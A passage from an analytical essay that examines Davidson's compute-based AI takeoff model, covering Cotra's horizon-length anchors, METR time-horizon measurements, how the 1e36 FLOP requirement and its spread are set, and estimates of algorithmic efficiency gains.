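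Davidson's AGI, which has to do everything, is more likely to need efficient learning than a system that only has to speed up growth. But even his definition allows organisations a year to adapt a task for AI, and developers could use that year to retrain a model that learns slowly. Retraining would work well for a new task that a million people do, but badly for a job in which each client or building brings something new to learn.

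Cotra based the estimate of months or years on evolution. Natural selection probably tuned animals' brains for learning, and each generation lasted months or years. She calls this a "naive" default, and it is weak evidence about machines because researchers can grade a learner every few minutes if they know what to look for, while selection could act only on survival and reproduction.

The compute needed then depends on what fraction of the data points must be long. If 1% of them last a year and the rest last a second, the average is 3.7 days, and training takes 5.5 OOMs more compute than if they all lasted a second. If only one in a million lasts a year, the average is about 32 seconds and the increase is 1.5 OOMs.

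Cotra also tried a model in which skills learned on short tasks partly carry over to longer ones. A fraction $q$ of the data goes to one-second horizons, the same fraction of what remains goes to ten-second horizons, and so on up to 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes with $q$ = 0.8 and 4.4 years with $q$ = 0.2, which changes the requirement by about 5 OOMs. Nobody knows the right value of $q$.

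### Learning long tasks from short ones

Cotra herself listed most of the reasons why long horizons might be unnecessary. People can reward behaviour that tends to lead to good results later, as adults do when they praise a child for finishing homework. Developers can train a model on short steps of reasoning, run many steps in a row, and then train the model to imitate the result. Some skills learned on short problems extend to long ones. For example, a large enough network trained on arithmetic with increasingly long numbers may learn rules that work for numbers of any length.

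Long-range skills may also be simple enough to learn from a few examples. A match in the video game Dota 2 lasts about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's system learned to play well with a horizon of about two minutes. Its fast combat made up for mediocre strategy. This result is encouraging for a system that only has to win, but less so for AI that has to do every task, because strategy is one of those tasks.

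*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* adds that developers can do most of the training on other tasks, or on easier versions of the long task, and finish with a little data from the long task itself. Putting the task's full length into Cotra's formula would then overestimate the compute. It tentatively concludes that horizon length isn't a practical basis for precise estimates. It leans towards short horizons because researchers have often found ways to turn long problems into short ones.

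AI Futures Project applies the idea of chaining to human careers. Mark Zuckerberg spent twenty years building Facebook, but he worked on one stage at a time, first writing the website, then raising money and hiring people. He needed the skills for many shorter tasks, plus the ability to plan, remember and learn new skills as he went. Once an AI has these general abilities, longer projects should require little more. AI Futures Project therefore expects that going from one-second tasks to one-day tasks requires more new skills than going from one-year tasks to 100,000-year tasks, though both are increases of about 5 orders of magnitude.

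This narrows the disagreement but doesn't settle it. Chaining depends partly on the ability to pick up new skills, which Cotra thought might need long training. If a model can learn that ability from short tasks, the case for long horizons mostly fails; otherwise, chaining will work only for projects whose parts are already familiar to the model.

Cotra thought researchers would need years to develop techniques for shortening horizons, and that horizons of a few minutes were more plausible in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020. Davidson's requirement assumes 2020 algorithms and two to five years of preparation. A method invented later may therefore count as algorithmic progress towards 1e36, rather than as evidence that 1e36 was too high, even if it reduces the compute developers actually need.

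### Cotra's change of view in 2022

In 2022 Cotra gave more weight to short horizons and brought her median date for TAI forward from about 2050 to 2040, though she thought the previous two years had produced little evidence that meta-learning takes little compute. Some people saw human-like efficiency in EfficientZero, which had learned Atari games from about two hours of play each. Cotra disagreed, because in those hours the network mostly learned how the game worked, which a person would see within about a minute.

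She had changed her mind about what the AI had to do. She had pictured a model doing almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. She now thought that automating most of machine-learning research would be enough, since the resulting AI progress would soon produce systems that could do the rest. Such a model might never need to learn unfamiliar skills efficiently. It could train on huge amounts of code, and most of the reasoning behind a program is visible in the program, whereas a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking and experimentation behind it.

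She also added an anchor for a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain, with a horizon of about one second. Her original short-horizon anchor was centred on 32 seconds, so the shorter horizon lowers the estimate by another 1.5 OOMs.

These are good reasons to expect TAI sooner, but most of them don't lower the requirement for performing all cognitive tasks. Cotra still expected efficient learners to arrive eventually, after less efficient coding models had sped up AI research. In Davidson's terms, her update mainly implies that the software multiplier could rise quickly before anyone reaches the requirement.

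### The length of tasks models can complete

When Cotra wrote her update, there was no standard way to measure how long a task an AI could handle. The nonprofit METR introduced one in 2025. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed human experts on tasks from two test suites, HCAST and RE-Bench, and on 66 shorter ones. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR ran each model about eight times on every task and fitted a curve to the results:

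$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a - b \log t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the time the task takes a person, $p(t)$ is the model's chance of success, and $a$ and $b$ are numbers fitted separately for each model. The 50% time horizon is the value of $t$ at which $p(t)$ is one half. A model with a time horizon of one hour has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes an expert an hour, however long the model spends on it.

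From 2019 to early 2025 the time horizon doubled about every seven months, and growth has since sped up. In January 2026 METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on a revised set of tasks, which shortened its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November and uses much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth per year.

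The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Equal ratios of task length also don't represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of task length, so the data don't yet support AI Futures Project's expectation that the steps get easier as tasks get longer.

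Longer tasks have been harder to measure well. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks in an important range of lengths, mostly in cybersecurity and machine learning, which developers train for directly. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours as illegitimate.

The tasks are also tidier than most work. Kwa has since noted that many are well defined and need no knowledge of an existing project. Models do worse when the work calls for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models Epoch AI tried on tasks from its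 own work met its standard for employees.

Even with these limits, the results suggest that models complete long tasks mainly by chaining many short steps. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models that had to answer without writing out any reasoning. GPT-5.5 had a 50% chance of correctly answering questions that take people about three minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, which could reason in writing and use tools, had a time horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks. The two tests use different questions, so the ratio between the two times is only a rough guide. Still, the evidence for chaining is a reason to put more weight on the short-horizon estimates for software work that is easy to check.

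### The cost of feedback on long tasks

Developers do train models on longer tasks, mostly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and receives a score. This gives little feedback for the compute it uses. A pass or fail grade carries at most one bit of information, and if an attempt runs to a million tokens, the model performs a million forward passes to get that bit. In next-word prediction, the model would get a separate score for each of those tokens.

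A grade carries a full bit only if the model succeeds about half the time. If it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, the average grade carries about 0.01 bits. The compute needed per bit of feedback rises in proportion to the length of the attempt, and faster if the model also fails more often on longer tasks. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* adds that reinforcement learning needs proportionally more samples as tasks get longer, because the estimates of which changes to the model would help become noisier. If each sample is a whole attempt, total compute grows with the square of task length, faster than Cotra's formula assumes.

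Large numbers of long attempts are impractical for this reason. Language models learn from billions of predicted words, but a billion video games of ten hours each would take ten billion hours of play, as AI Futures Project points out. Progress has been fast anyway, and the same post quotes a possible explanation from METR's researchers, who suggested in 2025 that reinforcement learning after the main training run might lengthen time horizons more efficiently than a larger main run would. The main run has already taught the model most of what it needs, so a modest number of long attempts can improve it substantially. In Cotra's terms, the share of long data points would be small and the requirement would stay near the short-horizon figure.

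*METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* expects the recent rapid growth in time horizons to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a large share of developers' compute and can no longer expand as quickly as it did from a small base. The November doubling time of about 110 days (3.6 months) is longer than the 89 days METR estimated in January, but the November update added new tasks, so the two figures may not be comparable. Developers have evidently had enough compute for the practice that week-long tasks require, but neither figure measures how much compute they used for each useful grade.

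### From a week to a year

For some projects, a model that can do a week's work may need only to repeat this fifty times to do a year's. A large program with good tests, for example, can be split into pieces, and the model can use the tests to check whether each piece works. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026 models would have an even chance of completing software tasks of this kind that take people years or decades. It expected 90% reliability only on those that take people hours or days.

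That difference in reliability matters more over a year. Suppose a job has 250 working days and one uncorrected mistake ruins it. A worker with a 99% chance of avoiding such a mistake each day has an 8% chance of finishing the year. People manage long jobs because they notice and repair their mistakes, including those that come to light months later. A model can practise this on short tasks when a failed test exposes the error at once, but less easily when the error is hiring the wrong person or choosing the wrong line of research.

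Someone who spends a year in a job also learns things that nobody has written down, such as which colleagues to trust or why the last attempt failed. METR's tasks mostly leave this out, since a newcomer has to be able to start each one without background knowledge of the project. A model can therefore have a time horizon of a week without the learning ability that Cotra's argument was about.

How much extra training a year-long task would need depends on how models learned the week-long ones. If they learned from graded attempts that each contained a full week's work, lengthening the attempts from 40 working hours to 2,000 would take 1.7 OOMs more training compute for the same number of attempts. If they learned mainly from feedback that arrived within a minute, a task that gives no useful feedback until the end of a working year would involve a delay about 5 OOMs longer than the ones they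 learned from. They might still succeed at it through chaining, with no extra training, but we can't determine that from a test made of week-long tasks with quick feedback.

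## From 1e35 to 1e36 and the spread around it

Cotra's median of about 1e35 FLOP is for transformative AI, which only has to speed up growth. Davidson multiplied it by ten to estimate the compute needed for AI that can do every cognitive task. The reason, given in a footnote in the *Takeoff speeds report*, is that AGI is harder than transformative AI. Open Philanthropy's summary repeats this increase as an assumption of the simulations. Some increase is easy to defend, but neither document explains why it should be tenfold.

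### What a factor of ten buys

Davidson's step from 1e35 to 1e36 FLOP is less than half the 2.5 OOMs of effective FLOP that separate GPT-2 from GPT-3. In Cotra's formula, ten times as much compute can train a model with 3.6 times as many parameters. It could instead lengthen the horizon tenfold, taking her medium anchor from 8.8 hours to a little under four days. That might be enough for the tasks that TAI can't do, but if TAI could learn from day-long data points while the hardest tasks needed year-long ones, the step would have to be 2.6 OOMs.

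There is also a case for adding nothing to the TAI estimate to reach AGI. Cotra's network anchors start from the human brain, and human brains already do all the work that people are paid for, so if a network of that size, trained as she describes, could match a person, it would already be AGI. The same goes for the nearly complete remote worker she had in mind in 2020. But she settled on a weaker system in 2022, and a median for that system would need a larger step to reach AGI.

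### Tenfold growth before full automation

Davidson's model can be used to check the step, because it estimates growth at each stage of automation. A simple version in the *Takeoff speeds report* gives the growth in world output that comes from AI:

$$\text{growth from AI} = 0.5 \times f \times g$$

Here $f$ is the share of cognitive tasks that AI has automated, $g$ is the growth rate of effective compute, and 0.5 is the share of world income that Davidson assigns to cognitive labour. If effective compute grows at 100% a year, automating 60% of tasks adds 30 percentage points of growth, ten times the recent rate of about 3%. The formula leaves out bottlenecks, the limits that unautomated tasks place on output. Including them would raise the 60% figure, while compute growth above 100% a year would lower it.

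The full simulations do include bottlenecks. In Open Philanthropy's table of median results, world output doubles every 8.4 years when AI is five years from being able to automate everything, and every 2.4 years when it is two years away. The second rate is growth of about 30% a year, so Cotra's target is reached roughly two years before Davidson's. Davidson thinks these growth rates are too high, because organisations in the model deploy AI as soon as it is ready.

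Converting this to compute requires the curve that links training compute to the share of tasks AI can do. In the model's code, AI can do half of all tasks at a point four-sevenths of the effective FLOP gap below the full requirement, measured in OOMs. From there, the requirement rises linearly in OOMs with the share of tasks, up to 100%. With a full requirement of 1e36 FLOP and a gap of 4 OOMs, AI needs about 1.5e34 FLOP of training to do 60% of tasks, 1.8 OOMs below the full requirement. A 1e35 FLOP training run produces AI that can do 78% of tasks.

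Adding one OOM therefore amounts to assuming that TAI can do 78% of tasks. That is plausible once bottlenecks are included, but if 60% were enough, Davidson should have added nearly two OOMs, which would put his median at about 6e36. He also added one OOM regardless of the size of the gap, though a wider gap increases the compute needed to go from 60% of tasks to all of them. That step takes 3.7 OOMs if the gap is 8 OOMs, the wide end of the range he finds plausible, and less than half an OOM if the gap is 1 OOM.

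The share of tasks that produces tenfold growth isn't fixed either. Davidson points out that automating 90% of tasks should raise output per person more than tenfold, which would add only about 1% a year to growth if it took 300 years but more than 20% a year if it took ten. Whether an AI counts as transformative therefore depends partly on how soon it follows earlier AIs, so the number of OOMs between Cotra's target and Davidson's varies across scenarios.

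### The hardest tasks

In the Full Takeoff Model, 1e36 FLOP is the training compute needed to automate the last, hardest task, and smaller, more specialised systems can do most of the others. On the model's curve, the figure is not very sensitive to what counts as "all" tasks. AI that can do 95% of tasks takes 6e35 FLOP to train, and AI that can do 99% takes 9e35. The final 5% of tasks adds about 70% to the compute, or less than a quarter of an OOM.

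The curve ends smoothly because Davidson drew it that way. He had no data on the hardest tasks, and his list of appendices still to add includes one on whether "there's a tail of tasks" at the top. If the last 1% of tasks needed 100 times as much compute as the rest, automating 100% of tasks would require about 1e38 FLOP, while automating 99% would still require just under 1e36.

A drawing by Moravec shows human abilities as a landscape that a rising tide of AI slowly floods. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* proposes a version in which each region's area represents the market value of the work, and its height represents how hard the work is for AI compared with people. The training requirement is then the height of the highest peak, however small its area.

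Lukas Finnveden's extrapolations of GPT models' scores on a set of language benchmarks give some evidence of how much more compute the hardest tasks might need. In his two projections, the last benchmark reached 90% about 4 to 5 OOMs of training compute after the first. Both projections leave out the benchmark on which models did worst, so the full gap is probably larger. Davidson subtracts 1 or 2 OOMs for more efficient ways of scaling, then adds 2 because paid work varies more than language benchmarks do.

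The reviewer thinks separate sources of difficulty could add up. AlphaStar's kind of training takes 4 OOMs more compute than GPT-1's. If the tasks that need it vary in difficulty as much as language tasks do, the hardest could take more than 8 OOMs more compute than the easiest language task. The reviewer notes that this matters only if people are paid to do tasks at both extremes.

A thin tail of very hard tasks might make little difference to the economy. In the simplified model in Open Philanthropy's summary, which leaves out machinery, automating half of tasks at least doubles output, and automating 95% raises it at least twentyfold. When Davidson adds a fixed amount of machinery, he guesses that even unlimited numbers of AGIs would raise output only about sixfold. A shortage of machines would therefore probably limit output before the unautomated 5% of tasks did. Growth forecasts could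 reasonably use the compute requirement for 95% of tasks, but the tail still matters for predicting when AI will be able to do all cognitive work.

The compute needed to automate all cognitive tasks can also change as AI advances, because people whose tasks AI takes over may move to new tasks that it can't yet do. Davidson replies that the requirement should include any tasks that appear along the way. This keeps the endpoint meaningful, but a longer takeoff gives people more time to find new work. Setting the requirement therefore depends on first forecasting how long takeoff will last, which is what the model is for.

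Partial automation can also make the remaining tasks easier. When a company automates one step of a process, it often standardises the steps around it, and a less capable AI can then do those too. Davidson accepts this objection but leaves the effect out because his uncertainty about the thresholds is already large. He expects that including it would make both very fast and very slow takeoffs less likely.

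### How the simulations draw the requirement

Each of Davidson's 10,000 simulations uses newly drawn values for the inputs. For nearly every input, he chose a conservative value, a best guess and an aggressive value. Half of the draws fall between the conservative value and the best guess, half fall between the best guess and the aggressive value, and none fall outside that range. Within each half, the draws are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. For example, his best guess is that doubling cumulative software research doubles the efficiency of algorithms 1.25 times, and his range runs from 0.8 to 5.

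The training requirement is the one exception, according to Open Philanthropy's summary. The program draws it from Cotra's whole distribution, moved up by one OOM, so it includes values far from 1e36. (Epoch AI's website for the model also reports an "aggressive" set of simulations that changes only this distribution.)

The rough reconstruction of Cotra's distribution from earlier, with a bell curve around each anchor, gives an idea of the spread. With Davidson's changes, it has the following percentiles:

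| Percentile | Training requirement (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 10th | 1e30 |
| 20th | 6e31 |
| 50th | 4e35 |
| 80th | 1e40 |
| 90th | 1e43 |

These numbers are approximations, not Davidson's own. The low end is the least reliable, because Cotra removed much of the probability from amounts of compute that companies could already afford. Even if the bell curves have a standard deviation of 2 OOMs instead of 3, the 10th and 90th percentiles are more than 11 OOMs apart, so whether Davidson should have added one OOM or two matters little by comparison.

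The median in the table is below 1e36 because Davidson also cut the probability of needing more compute than evolution used, from Cotra's 10% for TAI to 4% for AGI. The cut appears in a footnote to the summary, with no reason given. This is strange, since AGI is the harder target and should be more likely to need that much compute. The cut is hard to justify by arguing that repeating evolution's computation ought to be enough because it produced people, who can do every cognitive task. That argument is just as good a reason to lower Cotra's 10%, and it runs into Erdil's objection that evolution on Earth may have been lucky.

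If the other anchors share the 6 percentage points in proportion to their weights, the cut lowers the median by a factor of about 2.5, and Davidson's two changes together raise it from 1e35 to 4e35. He describes the median as about 1e36. This reconstruction is too rough to show that he is wrong, but the cut seems to offset part of the increase.

The cut has more effect on the chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. In the simulations, the 10th percentile for full automation is 2029, the 80th is 2070 and the 90th is 2100 or later. Simulations that draw a compute requirement above the evolution anchor almost certainly don't reach full automation by 2100. Keeping Cotra's 10% above the anchor, instead of cutting it to 4%, could have added up to 6 percentage points to a group that makes up only a little over a tenth of the simulations. The 4% is also not much given that it has to include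 the possibility that no amount of compute would have been enough with 2020 algorithms.

Davidson's median takeoff length of 2.9 years comes only from simulations that reach full automation by 2100. This excludes the simulations with the highest compute requirements. Takeoff tends to last longer when the requirement is high, so the median would probably be longer if he included them.

### What moves with the requirement

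In Davidson's worked cases, AI can automate all cognitive tasks in 2038 if the requirement is 1e33 FLOP, in 2044 if it is 1e36, and in 2050 if it is 1e39, a difference of about two years per OOM. But he also widens the effective FLOP gap across these cases, from 3 OOMs to 4 and then to 6. For any given requirement, a wider gap brings AGI sooner, because AI starts to speed up research at a lower level of compute. If he had kept the gap at 4 OOMs throughout, the first date would have been earlier than 2038 and the last one later than 2050.

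The simulations model this link as a medium correlation between the requirement and the gap. Davidson reasons that if AGI needs a very large amount of training compute, the most likely explanation is that some tasks need long-horizon training, and AI trained on short horizons could still do a good deal of valuable work long before AGI. For requirements of 1e38 FLOP or more, his best guess for the gap rises to 5 or 6 OOMs. This is reasonable if long horizons explain the high requirement, but less so if the brain comparison is simply off by a few OOMs, since that would raise or lower the requirements for easy and hard tasks together.

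High requirements also have a medium correlation with slow growth in AI investment. If AGI takes little compute to train, AI becomes valuable while the industry is still small, and a small industry can double its spending more easily than a large one. When the requirement is high, slower investment growth delays AGI while the wider gap brings it forward, so the two effects partly cancel in the forecast date, but both make takeoff longer.

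Davidson suspects he set the correlations in the simulations too high, which would make the extreme outcomes too extreme. But most of his inputs can't leave their ranges, which makes extremes rarer. He doesn't say which effect is larger. The program redraws the inputs other than the requirement when they imply that existing AI could already do more than it can, which lowers the median gap from 4 OOMs to 3.3.

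### Changing the figure alone

The model calculates the compute requirement for every share of tasks from only two inputs: the requirement for 100% of tasks and the gap between the requirements for 20% and 100%. The method, which Davidson calls "pretty hacky", stretches one fixed curve to fit these inputs, so the gap from about 1% to 20% is always half the gap from 20% to 100%.

A published critique of the model describes an odd result of this. Suppose someone thinks the hardest tasks need 1,000 times more compute than Davidson estimated, but would keep his estimate for 20% of tasks. In the model, they have to raise the requirement to 1e39 and also widen the gap to 7 OOMs. The table compares those settings with Davidson's best guess and with raising the requirement alone.

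| Share of tasks AI can do | 1e36, gap of 4 OOMs | 1e39, gap of 4 OOMs | 1e39, gap of 7 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1e36 | 1e39 | 1e39 |
| 50% | 5e33 | 5e36 | 1e35 |
| 20% | 1e32 | 1e35 | 1e32 |
| 10% | 1e31 | 1e34 | 3e30 |
| 5% | 4e30 | 4e33 | 3e29 |
| About 1% | 1e30 | 1e33 | 3e28 |

In the last column, the first tasks need less than a tenth as much training compute as before, although the new belief was only about the hardest tasks. This affects the forecast because the model assumes that investors "wake up" and spend much more on AI once it can do 6% of tasks. With the wider gap, this happens about two and a half years sooner. Raising the requirement alone has the opposite problem, because every task then needs 1,000 times more compute, including those that AI is closest to doing.

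The same thing happens in reverse when someone lowers the figure. In the critique's example, AI able to do 20% of tasks still needs 1e32 FLOP, but a clever technique then gets it to 100% with almost no extra compute. In Davidson's model, this makes the first tasks harder, delays the investors by three years and brings AGI forward by only a little over one year. When the critic changed the code to keep the lower thresholds fixed, AGI came 3.4 years sooner.

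The stretching can be defended, because if tasks are bunched closely together above 20%, they may well be bunched closely below it too. But Davidson himself doubts the particular shape. He writes in the *Takeoff speeds report* that his real best guess would make the distance from 1% to 20% at least as large as the distance from 20% to 100%. He halved it because the larger distance would often imply that AI could already do far more work than it does.

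Even the halved distance can cause this problem. If someone lowers the requirement to 1e30 and leaves the gap at 4 OOMs, the first 1% of tasks needs only 1e24 FLOP. PaLM had already used three times that by 2022. AI able to do 1% of tasks should have been worth about $500 billion a year, but the estimates Davidson found put AI revenue at $10 billion to $100 billion. He prefers a gap of 2 or 3 OOMs for a requirement this low, which puts the threshold for the first tasks between 3e25 and 1e27 and removes the contradiction.

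Anyone who changes the 1e36 estimate therefore also has to decide whether to change the requirements for easier tasks. Keeping the 20% threshold fixed requires changing the gap by one OOM for every OOM of change in the estimate, while keeping the requirement for the first 1% of tasks fixed requires changing it by two-thirds of an OOM. Davidson did the latter when he paired 1e39 with a gap of 6, though he may or may not have intended this. The inputs can't keep both fixed, so a forecaster who disagrees with him only about the hardest tasks has to edit the curve.

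## Counting better algorithms as extra compute

The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in 2026 was for Grok 4, a language model from xAI, and used about 5e26 FLOP. This is more than 9 OOMs below 1e36, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because xAI used 2025 algorithms and the 1e36 requirement assumes 2020 algorithms. To compare them, one multiplies the run's physical FLOP by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since 2020. Published estimates of this gain over three years range from a factor of two to several thousand.

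### How researchers measure efficiency

If an old method needs 3e22 FLOP to reach some benchmark score and a new one needs 1e22, the new method has a compute-equivalent gain of three. The most direct way to measure this gain is to train models with both methods. In 2020, Hernandez and Brown of OpenAI retrained six image classifiers published between 2012 and 2019 until each matched the accuracy AlexNet reached in 2012. The newest needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the compute needed to match AlexNet had halved about every 16 months.

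Cotra relied mainly on this result but assumed slower progress towards transformative AI, because researchers can tune their methods to an image benchmark but cannot yet do that for a transformative model. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. Davidson kept her assumption of slower progress, with efficiency doubling every 2.5 years, or growing about 1.3-fold a year. Open Philanthropy's summary describes this as conservative, since most measurements gave a doubling time of one to two years. According to the summary, a shorter doubling time would bring AGI forward by two to five years.

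Retraining old language models is expensive, so researchers mostly work from records of models that companies have already trained. One approach is to pick a level of ability and track how the compute needed to reach it falls over time. This relies on very few models, so it can produce absurd results. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and did about as well with a fifth of the compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to a factor of 244 million in a year.

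The other approach fits an equation that relates performance to model size, data and date. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used it to estimate that efficiency triples each year, which has become the standard figure. Its equation assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times too high.

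Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) collects estimates of algorithmic progress that range from 3-fold to 20-fold a year. The highest is Aaron Scher's, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold. The review's author, who also worked on the 3-fold estimate, now puts the rate at about 10-fold, with an interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. That figure includes post-training, the further training a model gets after its main run.

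*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found far less algorithmic progress. The progress shared across the industry totaled 7.5-fold to 11-fold, while the training compute of the top models rose nearly 5,000-fold. The paper treats the methods each company keeps to itself as a separate factor, which may explain part of the disagreement.

### 2020 or 2022 algorithms

Open Philanthropy's summary gives Davidson's median as 1e36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, while the model's website specifies 2022 algorithms. Both report the same results, including a median of 2043.3 for full automation, so they describe the same simulations. The 2020 label fits the derivation better because the 1e36 figure comes from Cotra's 2020 estimates.

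The difference is small at the rates Davidson considered. If efficiency doubles every 2.5 years, it grows by a factor of 1.7 in two years, so 1e36 2020 FLOP would become 6e35 2022 FLOP. If it doubles every year, it grows by a factor of 4, and the estimate would fall to 2.5e35. Neither change matters when the distribution's 10th and 90th percentiles are more than 11 OOMs apart.

If algorithms improved 10-fold a year, progress from 2020 to 2022 would count as a 100-fold increase in compute, which is harder to ignore. But Epoch AI's author thinks progress may have sped up with the recent growth of post-training, so there is little reason to apply the 10-fold rate to those years.

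### The largest runs in 2022 FLOP

Grok 4 dates from 2025, and some later models are probably larger. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* estimates that a 2026 frontier model, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5, used 1.3e27 FLOP of training compute. The table converts the compute of both runs into 2022 FLOP, counting three years of algorithmic progress for Grok 4 and four for the 2026 model.

| Efficiency gain per year | Grok 4 (5e26 FLOP) | 2026 model (1.3e27 FLOP) | OOMs from the 2026 model to 1e36 |
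|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold (Davidson) | 1e27 | 4e27 | 8.4 |
| 2-fold (doubling yearly) | 4e27 | 2e28 | 7.7 |
| 3-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 1e28 | 1e29 | 7.0 |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI's author) | 5e29 | 1e31 | 4.9 |
| 20-fold (Scher) | 4e30 | 2e32 | 3.7 |

The gap between the estimates from the slowest and fastest rates grows by a factor of 15 each year, reaching a factor of about 50,000 after four years. On Davidson's best-guess curve, AI can do its first 1% of tasks at 1e30 FLOP and 20% at 1e32. The slowest rate puts the 2026 model well below 1e30, while the fastest puts it above 1e32.

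The fast rates can't continue for long if efficiency has a ceiling. Epoch AI's 2023 interactive model included a ceiling based on a poll of its staff, with a median of about 5 OOMs above 2023 efficiency. Developers would reach that median in 2028 if efficiency grew 10-fold a year, or in about 2034 if it grew threefold a year.

The physical compute figures are uncertain too, because companies rarely publish them. For some models, Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* infers compute from benchmark scores. That is reasonable for a list of large models, but it would be circular to use those entries to measure how efficiently developers turn compute into benchmark scores. The figures also cover only the final training run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* notes that GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 if experiments are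 included.

An industry-wide rate may also fit a particular run badly. xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than anyone had used before, but evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, reports a suspicion that xAI lacked its rivals' algorithmic improvements. If so, the table overstates Grok 4's effective compute. Such differences can be large. In one version of the analysis in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 186 times as much out of their compute as those at the 10th, even after allowing for the date and the developer.

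### Gains that grow with scale

All these conversions assume that a better algorithm is worth the same multiple of compute in a small training run as in a huge one. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* disputes this by comparing two kinds of network, LSTMs and transformers. LSTMs, the older kind, read a sequence one step at a time. Transformers, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, can process the whole sequence at once, and nearly all current language models use them.

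Droppo and Elibol had trained both kinds on speech in 2021. For each, the avoidable part of the error fell as a power of training compute, with an exponent of 0.167 for LSTMs and 0.197 for transformers. The two did equally well at $C_0$ = 3.5e18 FLOP. For a transformer trained with compute $C$, the LSTM that matches it therefore needs

$$C_{\text{LSTM}} = C_0 \left(\frac{C}{C_0}\right)^{0.197/0.167} = C_0 \left(\frac{C}{C_0}\right)^{1.18}$$

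Dividing by $C$ gives the transformer's compute-equivalent gain, $(C/C_0)^{0.18}$. This is about 10 at 1e24 FLOP and about 1,400 at 1e36. The reviewer calculates the ratio between them directly:

$$\left(10^{36-24}\right)^{0.18} = 10^{2.16} \approx 150$$

Someone who measured the transformer's advantage at 1e24 FLOP and assumed it was the same at every scale would underestimate the advantage at 1e36 FLOP by a factor of about 150. The reviewer thinks a change this important might happen every five to ten years. If three happened before AGI, the combined underestimate would be a factor of several million.

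The transformer doesn't lower the 1e36 estimate, because it was already standard in 2020. But if a future architecture improves with scale faster than the transformer does, tests on today's models will understate how much compute it would save in a run large enough for AGI.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, studied the same effect in text. To account for the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023, they trained small transformers with and without various modern components. Most components gave less than a twofold gain, and everything they tested, including the switch from LSTMs, gave a combined gain of 7.9-fold. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7-fold, so multiplying the results of separate papers can overstate progress. Adding published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested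 still left the total below 100-fold.

They then trained LSTMs and transformers of increasing size, up to 29 million parameters. The transformer's advantage rose from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as the target became harder to reach. Extrapolating to 1.3e22 FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023, they found that switching to transformers gave a factor of 352. The Chinchilla rule for balancing parameters and data gave another factor of 3.7, and all other improvements gave 2.6. Multiplied together, these come to about 3,360. The transformer and the Chinchilla rule, whose value grows with scale, account for 88% of that total on a log scale.

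The LSTM runs used less than 1e17 FLOP, so extrapolating to 1.3e22 goes five OOMs beyond anything in the experiment. The total would be 485 if the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller, and about 36,000 if it were 25% larger. The reviewer's calculation is just as sensitive to the exponents. Gundlach and colleagues measured exponents of 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for transformers, and with these the transformer would be worth 45,000 times more at 1e36 than at 1e24, rather than 150 times more.

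Their finding also casts doubt on the threefold rate as a measure of progress since 2020. A series of ever larger modern transformers appears to gain 63% in efficiency each year when compared with LSTMs, but gains nothing after an initial factor of two when compared with a plain transformer. More than half of the models in Ho and colleagues' dataset weren't transformers, so some of the growth rate they estimated may reflect the widening gap between transformers and LSTMs. A forecaster who starts from 2020 algorithms shouldn't count that gap as progress.

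### What counts as a 2020 algorithm

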